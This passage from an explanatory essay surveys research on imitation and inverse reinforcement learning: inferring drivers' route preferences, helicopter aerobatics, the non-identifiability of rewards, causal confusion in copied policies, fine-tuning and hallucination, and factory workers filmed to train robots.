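Ziebart and colleagues did much the same with GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described each road by features such as its type, speed and number of lanes, along with the turns between roads, and expressed the inferred penalties in seconds of driving. One that a driver would be unlikely to mention in an interview was a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for each new stretch of road, which counted against routes made up of many short streets.

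They then predicted the drivers' routes on 7,403 other trips. The prediction matched at least 90 per cent of the route's distance on 53 per cent of trips, compared with 43 per cent for a program that assumed drivers took the fastest route. That is a useful improvement, but the prediction still missed more than a tenth of the route's distance on nearly half of the trips. One set of weights also had to represent all 25 drivers.

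The formula needs changes when actions have random results, since a driver should not get credit for a lucky run of green lights. A later version, maximum *causal* entropy, accounts for this randomness. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called it the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning at the time.

### A helicopter that flew better than its teacher

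Expert pilots can make a radio-controlled helicopter flip over repeatedly in place. To specify such a manoeuvre for a computer, someone has to give the helicopter's position, speed and angle at every moment, and the helicopter has to be able to fly the resulting path.

Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, began with hand-written target paths and a reward with 24 features. They used inverse reinforcement learning on a pilot's flight to find the weights, but many of the intermediate weights were unsafe to try on a real helicopter. So they adjusted the weights by hand wherever the helicopter's flying differed most from the pilot's. For example, the helicopter's early flips wobbled, unlike the pilot's, so they increased the penalty for sudden changes in the controls.

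The helicopter learned flips, rolls and "funnels", which are fast sideways circles with the nose or tail pointing at the centre. It flew 12 circuits of a tail-in funnel with a typical position error of 1.5 metres. Expert pilots can keep this up for one or two circuits at most.

Hand-written paths did not work for the tic-toc, in which the helicopter swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum. In *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008) instead inferred the path from a pilot's demonstrations. They treated each demonstration as a flawed copy of a single flight the pilot intended. He might drift to one side in one attempt and run slightly late in another. The program alternated between lining up the demonstrations in time and estimating the intended path, using a model of how the helicopter moves. Averaging the demonstrations would have produced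 a path that no helicopter could follow. With the inferred path, the helicopter flew the tic-toc on its first attempt.

In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010), a pilot gave about ten demonstrations of each manoeuvre or airshow, and the researchers used about five of the better ones. The path inferred from these had rounder, more consistent loops than the pilot had flown. He agreed that the helicopter flew better than he had in his demonstrations. This is one pilot's opinion, but the recorded positions also show that the helicopter typically kept closer to the intended path than he did.

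This is the best-known success of learning a goal from an expert, but the program inferred a path, not a reward function. The researchers then chose a reward that penalised departures from the path, and found that a fairly wide range of such rewards worked. An intended path describes an airshow well, because the show should look the same every time, but it does not describe driving in traffic well.

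Coates and colleagues supplemented the demonstrations by specifying that a good flip stays in one place and that a loop lies in a vertical plane. Experts could state these parts of the goal, and the program learned the rest from the demonstrations.

### Too many explanations

Behaviour alone does not determine the reward behind it. The Gradient gives the example of a reward of zero for everything, which makes all behaviour equally good and is therefore consistent with anything an expert does. Ng and Russell worked out the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal. To choose among them, they preferred rewards that make the expert's action much better than the next best one, and that are small and mostly zero. These preferences are sensible, but they come from the designer, not from the expert's behaviour.

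Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for instance, leaves the best policy unchanged. More observations can remove other kinds. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that watching an expert act optimally in enough different environments leaves only the harmless ambiguity (cited in Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*). If the commuter's quieter route took 16 minutes one morning, her choice would show whether c was above or below 6. Anyone recording an expert for this purpose should therefore vary the situation instead of repeating it.

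But Amin and Singh assume that the expert acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer can learn from someone who may make mistakes. They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases and errors. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and for any reward, some planner produces exactly that policy.

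Here are three ways to explain the commuter's original choices:

| What she wants | How she chooses | Ordinary morning | Roadworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short trips and few risky junctions | Picks the best route for her goal | Quieter route | Faster route |
| Long trips and many risky junctions | Picks the worst route for her goal | Quieter route | Faster route |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed habit | Quieter route | Faster route |

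The second explanation reverses both her goal and her competence, so the two changes cancel. In symbols, if the reversed planner −p treats every reward as its opposite, then (−p)(−R) = p(R). More observations cannot distinguish the first two explanations, because both predict the same routes in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, does not solve this problem. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The reversed explanation is about as short as the original, since it adds little more than two minus signs. The explanation from habit may be shorter than any realistic account of her goals and biases. The result depends partly on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the correct explanation is the shortest. They argue that the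 result holds for any reasonable language, but acknowledge that nobody has settled what "reasonable" means.

People assume that others are usually fairly good at getting what they want, so nobody would seriously believe that the commuter is trying to have an accident and failing every day. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a program cannot learn this assumption from observations alone. They propose building such assumptions into the program, and note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that people already share these assumptions.

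A general assumption of competence is enough to reject the reversed explanation, but ordinary mistakes are harder to identify. Suppose the commuter avoids a junction because she thinks it is ten times as dangerous as it is. Someone who knew the true danger but minded it ten times as much would make the same choices. A car with the accident statistics should take the first person through the junction more often, since she would want that if she knew the facts, but keep avoiding it for the second. More recordings of her driving would not distinguish the two cases, but asking her how dangerous she thinks the junction is might.

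### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

In practice, designers build in assumptions about how people choose, most commonly that people act optimally or that they make random mistakes as the maximum-entropy formula describes. These assumptions are simplifications, so it matters how much a small inaccuracy distorts the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) studied this mathematically in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measured the distance between the inferred reward and the true one on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order, and worked out exactly which departures from the assumed model keep this distance below a given limit. They concluded that very mild inaccuracies in the model of the person can lead to very large errors in the reward.

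A traffic light shows how this can happen. Imagine a driver who would never knowingly run a red light, but who fails to notice one in every thousand. The maximum-entropy formula has no place for inattention, so the program treats each missed light as a choice. Suppose that waiting costs her a minute and that, as for the commuter, each minute has a weight of −0.5. To make running the light a one-in-a-thousand choice, the program has to give it a penalty of

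ln(999) + 0.5 ≈ 7.4,

which is equivalent to about 15 minutes of driving. A car that maximised this reward would deliberately run a red light to save 20 minutes. If the driver had missed only one light in a million, the penalty would have been equivalent to about 29 minutes. The two drivers behave identically at more than 99.8 per cent of lights, and neither would ever choose to run one.

The program can also be wrong about what options a person had. If the 10-minute route was closed that morning, the commuter's choice of the 14-minute route is not evidence of a preference about junctions. Skalse and Abate cite 2020 work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues, who found that such mistakes can in some cases be catastrophic.

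These results show what can go wrong but not how often it does. They matter less for imitation because, as Skalse and Abate point out, a program that only needs to reproduce an expert's behaviour can use an inaccurate reward that leads to the right behaviour. Accuracy matters when someone wants to know what the expert values or to use the reward in new conditions, which was a main reason for inferring a reward in the first place.

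One way to reduce these errors is to model people more realistically, for example by allowing for short-sighted planning. Another is to learn from data how people turn goals into actions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists work of both kinds. But learning this from data does not avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the data must include some cases where the designer already knows, or assumes, what the person wanted.

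### Features that nobody listed

Suppose the commuter avoids the faster route because it passes a school, and does not mind junctions. If the designer has listed only minutes and junctions, the program will attribute her behaviour to the extra junction. The mistake makes no difference on her way to work, but in another town the program would avoid junctions she does not mind and choose routes past schools. More data on minutes and junctions would not reveal the mistake if the school and the junction always appeared together.

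Part of the articulation problem returns because someone still has to say which things matter, even though the expert no longer has to say how much each one matters. The surgeons' omissions are a reason to doubt that anyone's first list will be complete, although Michie thought specialists could produce one easily. Abbeel and Ng show that their method degrades gradually when the list is incomplete. If the missing part of the reward is small in every state, the loss in performance is small too. But the missing part would be very large in a rare state such as a child crossing the road.

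Programs can also construct features for themselves. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for this and tested the resulting policies on a stretch of simulated highway that was not in the training data. Later researchers used neural networks to represent the whole reward. But a more flexible reward can fit the demonstrations in more ways. At the extreme, a reward with a separate weight for every action in every state could fit any behaviour by giving a point for whatever the expert did, but it would provide no guidance in situations she never met. Learned features help when they capture something general, which the designer can check only by testing the reward in new situations.

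### Rewards from expert answers

A language model can learn from a doctor's answers or a poet's poems by predicting each next word, which is a form of behavioural cloning. This works less well when the answer does not show how the expert reached it. A finished poem, for example, does not include the lines the poet considered and rejected. A model rewarded for good answers could find its own way of reaching them by trial and error.

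In 2025, Locke Cai and Ivan Provilkov proposed a method for this called RARO, which trains two models together. One model answers questions, and may reason at length first. The other, a critic, compares that answer with an expert's and tries to identify the expert's. The first model earns a reward when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's. This resembles Abbeel and Ng's procedure, in which the program looks for a reward that favours the expert over its current policies and then trains a new policy on that reward. But in RARO nobody has to list features, because the critic reads the whole text. Cai and Provilkov tested RARO on an arithmetic game, mathematics problems and poetry. It did better than the other methods they tried that had no means of checking answers.

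Claudio Fanconi, Nicolás Astorga and Mihaela van der Schaar, also in 2025, used a related method to score each small piece of a model's reasoning on school mathematics problems. Researchers could use the inferred reward to help train a model and to choose among several solutions the model had written. Mathematics is a convenient test because researchers can compare the reward's scores with the correct answers. Poetry has no correct answers for this comparison, although it is closer to the kind of task for which people need an inferred reward.

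These methods can still infer the wrong goal, because more than one goal can explain the same data. A critic can identify an expert's poem by its quality, but also by its length or punctuation. If it relies on punctuation, the model will learn to copy the expert's punctuation. Training the critic and the model together helps somewhat, because once the model has copied the punctuation, the critic has to find another difference, though that difference may not be one the expert cares about.

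Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, acknowledge the same difficulty in a system meant to learn a professional's way of working. They call recovering someone's method from observation an ill-posed problem, because many explanations fit any limited set of observations. In their system, the professional helps define six criteria for good work, such as giving a clear next step, and corrects the system's drafts, so the system does not try to infer a reward from behaviour alone. In a small trial with 40 to 60 prompts per condition, the average score rose from 0.72 to 0.96 after the system turned the professional's material into guidance. But a language model gave the scores using the same six criteria. The trial therefore shows that the system followed what the professional had managed to state, but not how much of the unstated part it learned.

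## What a recording leaves out

Copying actions and inferring goals both start from a recording, which contains only what someone chose to log. Even an accurate recording of good work can mislead a program. The expert may have used information that the log omits, or the log may include a signal that accompanies her actions without causing them. A robot may also lack the hands and senses that made her actions work.

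### Treating one's own choice as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple game to show how hidden information can mislead a program that copies an expert. There are two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. Someone tells the expert where the prize is, and she opens that box.

The recordings show which box she opened and what she found, but not the tip she received. If the prize is equally often in each box, a program that learns to predict the recordings will expect her to open each box half of the time and to find the prize every time. Both predictions are correct. The trouble starts when the program has to choose for itself. It picks a box at random, since that is how her choices look to anyone who did not hear the tip. It then expects a prize with certainty, because every box that she opened contained one. In symbols,

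P(prize | a) = 1, but P(prize | do(a)) = 1/2,

where a means opening a particular box, and do(a) means opening it without knowing where the prize is. The expert's choice was evidence about the prize because she had the tip. The program's own choice is evidence of nothing, but the program treats it like hers. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

The error does more harm in a longer task. Their next example has five slot machines, one of which pays out 75 per cent of the time and each of the others 25 per cent. The expert knows which machine is best. She plays it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent.

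Suppose a program imitating the expert plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should lower the odds in favour of machine 3 over any other machine by a factor of 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. But if the program also treats its own play as the expert's, that play raises the odds by a factor of 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, so the odds double overall.

In one run of 20 rounds, such a program played the same wrong machine 19 times and won only five times. A second run settled mostly on another wrong machine, and a third found the best one. When the program learned only from the payouts and not from its own choices, all three runs ended mostly on the best machine. Three runs are only an illustration, but the result follows from the arithmetic.

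The remedy is to let the program act during training while the expert, who knows the hidden fact, shows what she would have done at each point. The program then learns to predict her answer after its own choices, which carry no information about that fact. DAgger collects similar answers for a different purpose, to prevent compounding error, which matters less as the copy becomes more accurate. Ortega and colleagues point out that the error from hidden information remains no matter how much data the program has.

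Recordings alone are not enough in general. If the program opens box 2 where the expert opened box 1, the recording does not show what would have happened next. The program cannot switch to a different recording in which she opened box 2, because the prize may have been somewhere else that day. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues called this an open problem and said that solving it would require some assumption about what the hidden fact might be. They expected it to matter little in many practical settings, where the program can observe enough to work out the hidden fact.

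*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) tests methods that make such assumptions. In one simulation, a four-legged robot walks through a maze in a changing wind that disturbs its compass. Programs that relied on the compass turned into walls when the wind changed direction. Methods that allowed for the hidden wind did not use the compass and found their way by position, joint angles and speed. But the researchers knew about the wind because they had added it themselves, and the pilots in *Learning to Fly* knew about the aiming point that their log left out. Someone who records a real expert may not know that anything is missing, especially if the expert cannot name the cue she uses.

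### Answers from people who know more

A language model can make the same mistake in conversation. Ortega and colleagues imagine one that takes orders at a fast-food restaurant and says the restaurant has cheeseburgers, though it hasn't seen the menu. When a customer corrects it, it agrees that the menu has tacos, but when asked again, it goes back to cheeseburgers. Its own guess is part of the conversation, and it treats that guess as if it came from someone who had read the menu.

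Developers also train language models on sample answers by people who know things the model does not. *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains what happens if the model copies such a person exactly. It asks for information only as often as she would, although it needs to ask more. It then has to fill the gap. If h is the fact that she knew, the model's answers follow

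P(answer) = Σ P(answer | h) P(h),

with the sum running over everything h might be. Drawing an answer from this formula is the same as guessing h and then answering as confidently as someone who knew it. A model can also copy too much caution. If it is better at mental arithmetic than the person it learns from, it will still use a calculator as often as she does.

A developer could try to supply everything the person knew along with each question. According to the post, this is impractical because people leave so much implicit, and when something is missing, the model outputs a guess without warning. An expert who tried to list what she had relied on would have the same difficulty as the surgeons who tried to explain their operations.

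Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, sets out a similar argument by John Schulman, then at OpenAI. If a model has already learned the fact in a sample answer, training teaches it to use that fact. If it has not, it may memorise the answer, which is harmless, or it may learn a general habit of producing something plausible. The developer cannot easily prevent this habit without knowing which facts the model has learned. The same problem arises when one company trains its model on answers from another company's model, which has learned different facts. One reader objected that in OpenAI's published results, models trained on sample answers made things up less often than models further trained with reinforcement learning.

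Gekhman, Yona and colleagues later ran controlled experiments, described in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They first asked Google's PaLM 2-S model each question many times, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then trained copies of the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

The copies learned unknown facts slowly, and these facts did little harm if training stopped early. But when a copy trained only on unknown facts continued until it had learned them, its accuracy on other questions that the original model reliably got right fell from 95.6 per cent at the early stopping point to 55.8 per cent. For a copy trained on facts that the original model sometimes got right, the same measure fell only from 98.4 to 97.5 per cent.

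*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) suggests that these errors are better explained by new facts interfering with similar ones the model already knows than by a learned habit of guessing. The researchers taught a small model to place invented towns in real countries. Some names resembled those of real cities, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random codes. After a million invented facts with city-like names, the model's accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 percentage points from its peak. With random codes, the drop was at most 4 points.

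New facts seem to interfere with stored facts about similar things. If the model had been learning to answer without knowledge, both kinds of name should have done similar damage, but they did not. Kaplan and colleagues reduced the problem by penalising the model for moving away from its earlier answers. In their main experiment, this cut the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts.

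However, Kaplan and colleagues counted only mistakes on questions that the model could previously answer, whereas Schulman's argument is mainly about questions it never could. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, come closer to testing it. They took answers that volunteers had written for training chatbots and split them into single claims. For each factual claim, they put five questions to a small model, Qwen 3 4B, to see whether it could consistently recall the fact. They then trained three copies on the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals each, and changed only which factual claims they kept in the answers. Finally, they asked each copy to describe 500 people who have Wikipedia pages:

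| Claims in the training answers that the model already knew | People it declined to describe | Share of its claims that were supported | Number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

The first copy declined far more often, even though all three had seen the same number of refusals. This is good evidence that answers containing unfamiliar facts teach a model to answer when it should not. Removing only some of these facts may achieve little, since the second copy was hardly more accurate than the third. Removing them also has a drawback, because the first copy gave fewer correct facts in total. In other tests, a model that Becker and colleagues trained in much the same way wrongly refused more questions. The training answers differed somewhat in length, and the experiment covered only one small model.

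*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that a model's made-up answers tend to resemble the answers it saw for unfamiliar training questions, so a developer can change its behaviour by replacing those answers with "I don't know". *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding a few known facts late in training also helps reduce hallucination.

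The problem has sources besides sample answers. The talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that models already make things up after their initial training on large collections of text, and that later training reduces this. But the initial training also teaches models to imitate people who knew things the models cannot see, so hidden information may contribute there too.

Becker and colleagues test the model instead of asking the writer what she knows. This works because the missing fact appears in the answer. But if a doctor recommends a test because a patient looks unwell in a way the doctor cannot describe, her answer may contain only the recommendation, and checking its claims would not reveal what she saw.

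### The brake light

Recording more to fill in missing information can make the imitation worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a program that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the program learns to brake when the light is on. A second program, trained on the same images with the dashboard covered, has to rely on the road and drives well.

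The first program can still score very well on the recordings. Suppose the log has ten entries per second, the driver brakes once a minute for two seconds, and the light shows whether she was braking in the previous entry. The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong only when she starts and stops braking, which is two entries out of 600, so it predicts 99.7 per cent of her actions correctly. But when the program drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car never brakes.

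De Haan and colleagues produced this effect in several simulated tasks by adding the expert's previous action to the program's input. In the video game Pong, they displayed it on the screen as a small number. The program trained with the number predicted the expert's moves better than the one trained without it, but played worse.

In an experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues with a realistic driving game, a program that saw where the car had recently been predicted recorded driving better than one that did not. When the programs drove, the first covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and needed more than twice as many interventions (2.94 against 1.30). It also had more collisions on average (6.49 against 3.38), though this number varied a lot between runs.

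A car's recent path largely shows what the driver was just doing, and she usually keeps doing it. A program can therefore predict most of her actions by repeating the last one, and fail only at the few, often important, moments when she does something different. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

Hidden information can also lead to causal confusion. Shao describes a road hazard as the hidden cause that makes the driver brake, which turns on the brake light. If the camera does not show the hazard clearly, the light may be the best remaining clue to it. When the expert cannot name a cue and nobody records it, the learner may therefore rely on a misleading substitute. The thrust rule in *Learning to Fly* was an early case of a program using the wrong signal.

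### Finding out what the expert responds to

Someone could test whether a driver responds to her own brake light by switching it on while the road is clear. If she does not brake, the light is not what makes her brake. Ordinary recordings rarely contain this test, because the light comes on only when she brakes.

De Haan and colleagues turn this idea into a method. They first divide what the program sees into n separate factors, any of which might or might not influence the expert. That gives 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. They train one network that can switch each factor on or off, so that it contains a policy for every set, and then choose between the policies in one of two ways:

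- *Ask the expert.* The program finds situations in which the policies disagree most and asks her what she would do. The policy that best matches her answers wins.
- *Try the policies.* The program runs different policies and compares their total scores, without further help from the expert.

With 30 factors, as in the Pong experiment, there are about a billion possible sets of causes. The method avoids trying them all by estimating how much each factor helps or hurts on its own.

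In two simple control tasks, trying out policies revealed the true causes after tens of runs. Asking the expert also helped, and took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds in one task and tens of thousands in the other. But asking the expert did not work in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suspect that agreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to how well a policy plays.

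Asking the expert and trying out policies both have drawbacks when experts cannot state the task. Asking requires the expert to respond to a situation outside her normal work, which is hard for a skill like cycling. Trying policies requires a score, and people often turn to demonstrations because they cannot write one. However, the score can be a single number for the whole attempt, so a person could supply it by watching. The method also needs the factors to be properly separate, and results got worse when de Haan and colleagues deliberately mixed them.

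In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the situation in which a task starts, so they need neither questions nor scores. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never discards a signal the expert really responds to, although it may keep some that it should discard. They tested it on only two simple simulated systems.

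### Misleading cues in newer robots

Many robot builders deal with the copycat problem by leaving out past observations. According to *BPP* (2026), most of the best robot policies use only the current observation, because adding earlier ones often makes them perform worse. But a robot without memory may not be able to tell whether it has already salted the soup, which any cook would know. As a compromise, *BPP* proposes showing the robot only a few key moments from the past.

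Misleading cues can also come from the background. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that learned to take a book from a shelf. The demonstrators pulled the book out horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. They used both movements equally often, but each was more common in front of a particular background colour. In the tests, the background was always white, the colour that usually went with horizontal pulling.

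One method for finding bad demonstrations attributed the robot's failures to the book lying on top, which should have determined the robot's movement. Another method, Cupid, traced the failures to the demonstrations of horizontal pulling in front of a white background. After the researchers rebalanced the data using Cupid's results, the robot succeeded 84 per cent of the time.

The demonstrators could have told the robot's designers that the background did not matter, but only if someone had thought to ask. A complete explanation would have to cover what they ignored as well as what they used.

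*What Matters, When?* (2026) reports that ignoring irrelevant parts of a scene without being told remains an unsolved problem, even for large models trained on varied data. It cites tests in which irrelevant objects misled ACT, the chunking policy from the 2023 Stanford experiments, and others in which irrelevant parts of the scene affected large pretrained robot models. One remedy removes distractions from the camera image while the robot is working.

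### Filming factory workers

Some companies hope to give robots this experience by filming people at work. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes Shoba Kirubakaran, who has worked for ten years at a textile factory in Karur, southern India, and makes $90 a month. She was packing aprons while wearing a camera that recorded every movement of her hands. It was the third time someone had told her to wear one. She learned from NPR's reporter that the footage would help train robots to do her job.

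DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) reports that thousands of Indian factory workers wear such cameras. At a garment factory outside Delhi, staff told tailors that the cameras would show clients the quality of their work and lead to higher pay, according to The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026). The tailors did not believe this. They opened the cameras, put the memory cards into their phones and found recordings of their hands and conversations. NPR reports that some people sign up for such work and are paid by the hour, but that many appear to be given no explanation or choice. Astha Kapoor, who studies technology's effects on society, told NPR that this was exploitation.

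Secrecy also makes the recordings less useful, because a worker who does not know what the camera is for cannot point out what it misses.

A camera misses most of what a demonstrator's hands feel. Rajeshkumar Ramaswamy, who works for Objectways, a company in Karur that sells such recordings, gave NPR an example. Many people in India eat from stainless steel plates, which a robot can grip hard or even drop without damage, but the same pressure could shatter a ceramic plate. Videos of a demonstrator picking up each plate may look much the same, because the difference is in how hard she presses and how she reacts when the plate begins to slip. She probably could not say exactly how much force she used either.

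The robot's body is different too. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026), a survey of this research, notes that such videos contain no robot actions, and that people and robots differ in shape, viewpoint and the movements available to them. It describes four ways to use the videos anyway:

- convert them into demonstrations in a robot's format
- extract information about the actions and the task, which then guides the robot's training
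- use them to train the part of the program that interprets images
- learn from them to predict actions and their effects.

For the first approach, *EgoLive* (2026) lists several systems that alter the images to reduce the visible difference between a person and a robot.

Laboratories have made progress with little video. *HumanEgo* (2026) reports bridging the gap with 30 minutes of human video for each of four tasks: serving a croissant, restacking cups, watering flowers with two arms and turning a table's crank through three full revolutions. A designer may be able to choose a suitable grip for tasks like these in advance, so the video need not show it. That would be harder for a job such as chick-sexing, where the right pressure depends on what the fingers feel from moment to moment.

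Human video also seems to work better as a supplement to robot data than this result might suggest. *ActiveScale* (2026) cites a study by Simar Kareer and colleagues, who found that robots can begin to benefit from human video once they have been trained on sufficiently diverse robot data. *ActiveScale* itself uses the head movements people make to look for an object or see round an obstacle, which head cameras record almost by accident. Few people would mention these movements if asked how they do a job, but a robot with a movable camera can learn from them.

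Objectways also tries to make the person more like the robot. Young men with cameras on their heads use handheld robot claws to screw lids on and off bottles, about 100 times for each recording task. This removes much of the difference between human and robot hands and shows that the job is possible with claws. But the men can still feel a lid resist through the handles, and a robot that learns only from the video gets no information about that resistance.

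In Urbančič and Bratko's experiment with a simulated crane, half of the volunteers worked from dials alone, so a computer could log everything they knew about the crane. This will not work for every job, since someone who cannot feel a plate slipping may drop it. For the claws, the alternative is a force sensor, which would record some of what the men feel. The designer would then have to check that the robot had not learned to treat a result of the person's action as a reason for it, as with the brake light, because the force on a lid depends partly on how hard the person is already turning it.

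## When the expert's behaviour is not the behaviour wanted

Even a recording that captures everything a demonstrator saw, felt and did can be a poor guide, because people do not always behave as they want a machine to behave. They make mistakes and fall into habits. Two demonstrators may use incompatible methods, and hardly anyone does a job in the way that would best teach it. There are also jobs nobody can demonstrate, such as a robot's backflip.

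### Skilled and unskilled demonstrators

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, measured how much the demonstrator's skill matters. Six people controlled simulated robot arms remotely, and each recorded 50 demonstrations per task. Two of them were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. The researchers trained one program by plain behavioural cloning and another that also had a memory of recent moments. These are the success rates for putting a drink can in a bin and fitting a square nut over a rod:

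| Who gave the demonstrations | Can, plain | Can, with memory | Nut, plain | Nut, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced pair (100) | 56.7% | 92.0% | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Adequate pair (100) | 72.0% | 95.3% | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Experienced pair (100) | 83.3% | 99.3% | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Experienced and inexperienced pairs (200) | 76.0% | 100% | 46.7% | 73.3% |

The operators' skill made a large difference, especially to the plain clone. More surprisingly, adding the inexperienced pair's recordings to the experienced pair's (bottom row) worsened the plain clone but improved the program with memory. Perhaps recent movements help a program distinguish a hesitant operator from a confident one, so that it does not have to blend their behaviour. All the figures somewhat overstate performance, because they come from the best version of each program during training.

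If bad demonstrations do harm, one obvious remedy is to discard them. *CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the mixed recordings published by Mandlekar's group, using a newer, generative type of policy. On the nut task, the policy succeeded 79.7 per cent of the time when trained on all 300 demonstrations, 70.7 per cent when trained on a random half, and 76.5 per cent when trained on the shortest half. Keeping the shortest demonstrations is a crude way to favour skill, since clumsy operators take longer. This worked better than choosing at random, but none of the selection methods tested was significantly better than keeping everything, though the experiment was too small to rule out a useful gain.

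Favouring skill barely helped when only a quarter of the recordings were used. The shortest 75 demonstrations included 60 by the most skilled operators, yet they led to a success rate of 63.0 per cent, against 62.5 per cent for a random 75. The shortest recordings may be so alike that they leave out situations the robot will meet. But a method meant to pick the most varied demonstrations did worse, with a success rate of 41.7 per cent. It chose 51 demonstrations by the least skilled operators and two by the most skilled.

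One difficulty is measuring the quality of demonstrations. Xu and colleagues proved that one published score, meant to reward smooth movement, stays the same when the positions in a recording are shuffled, so it cannot distinguish a smooth path from a jerky one. In practice it ranks demonstrations almost exactly by length. The benefit of selecting demonstrations is also easy to misjudge. In one comparison, discarding the longest quarter of the demonstrations seemed to raise success from 76.7 to 86.7 per cent. When the researchers changed how they tested the policies from the same three training runs, the gain became a loss of one percentage point.

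*Quality over Quantity* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a method that estimates how each recorded action affects the trained policy. The reported success rates were up to 23.2 per cent higher in simulation and 30.0 per cent higher on real robots than with selection based on features of the states and actions. Xu and colleagues did not test this method. For now, someone with mixed recordings of a simple task probably loses little by keeping them all.

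No selection method can remove a fault that every recording shares. The clean-up effect seen in the early flight clones removes slips that vary between recordings, but not habits. If every driver in the data rolls through stop signs, the data contains no better example to select, and a program that infers goals may infer that drivers want to do this.

### Left, right and straight ahead

Two skilled people can also spoil each other's demonstrations. Suppose a branch has fallen in the road. Half the drivers steer 20 degrees to the left to pass it, and the other half steer 20 degrees to the right. A policy that always outputs the same angle x in this situation has an average squared error of

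½(x − 20)² + ½(x + 20)² = x² + 400.

The error is smallest at x = 0, which takes the car straight into the branch. Passing safely on either side has an error of 800, twice the error at x = 0. More recordings would not help, because the program has already found the best single prediction. Better drivers would not help either, because nobody in the data made a mistake.

One remedy is a policy that assigns probabilities to several actions. Mandlekar and colleagues' program with memory does this. When they restricted it to one predicted action, it did worse on the recordings from all six operators. Its success rate fell most, by 58 per cent of its previous value, on a task in which two arms pass a hammer between them. This result is consistent with the averaging problem, although predicting a range of actions may also help with ordinary noise.

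The policy then has to stick to its choice. If it chooses again many times a second while the car is still in the middle of the road, the car may turn left, then right, and reach the branch before it has moved to either side. Action chunking helps to prevent this. *Learning to Fly* avoided the problem by training on one pilot at a time, but this leaves fewer recordings for each program. It also requires somebody to know which recordings share a style, which is harder with thousands of drivers than with three pilots.

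### Doing a task and teaching it

Someone who makes coffee efficiently in her own kitchen never opens the cupboard with the spare beans, so a robot watching her will not learn where they are. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that the best way to do a task can be a poor way to convey its goal, even to a program that expects the demonstrator to act optimally.

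In one example, a person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. She goes first and can make two items. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. At θ = 0.49, she very slightly prefers staples.

- *She does what is best for now.* She makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers only that θ is below 0.5, takes the middle of that range (0.25) as its estimate, and makes 90 staples. These are worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9 to her.
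- *She teaches.* She makes one of each, worth 1.00. The robot infers that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

By giving up 0.02 herself she gains 4.1 from the robot. When she prefers staples, teaching pays as long as

1 + 50 > (2 + 90)(1 − θ),

which means θ above 41/92, or about 0.446. With a stronger preference for staples than that, she does better simply to make them.

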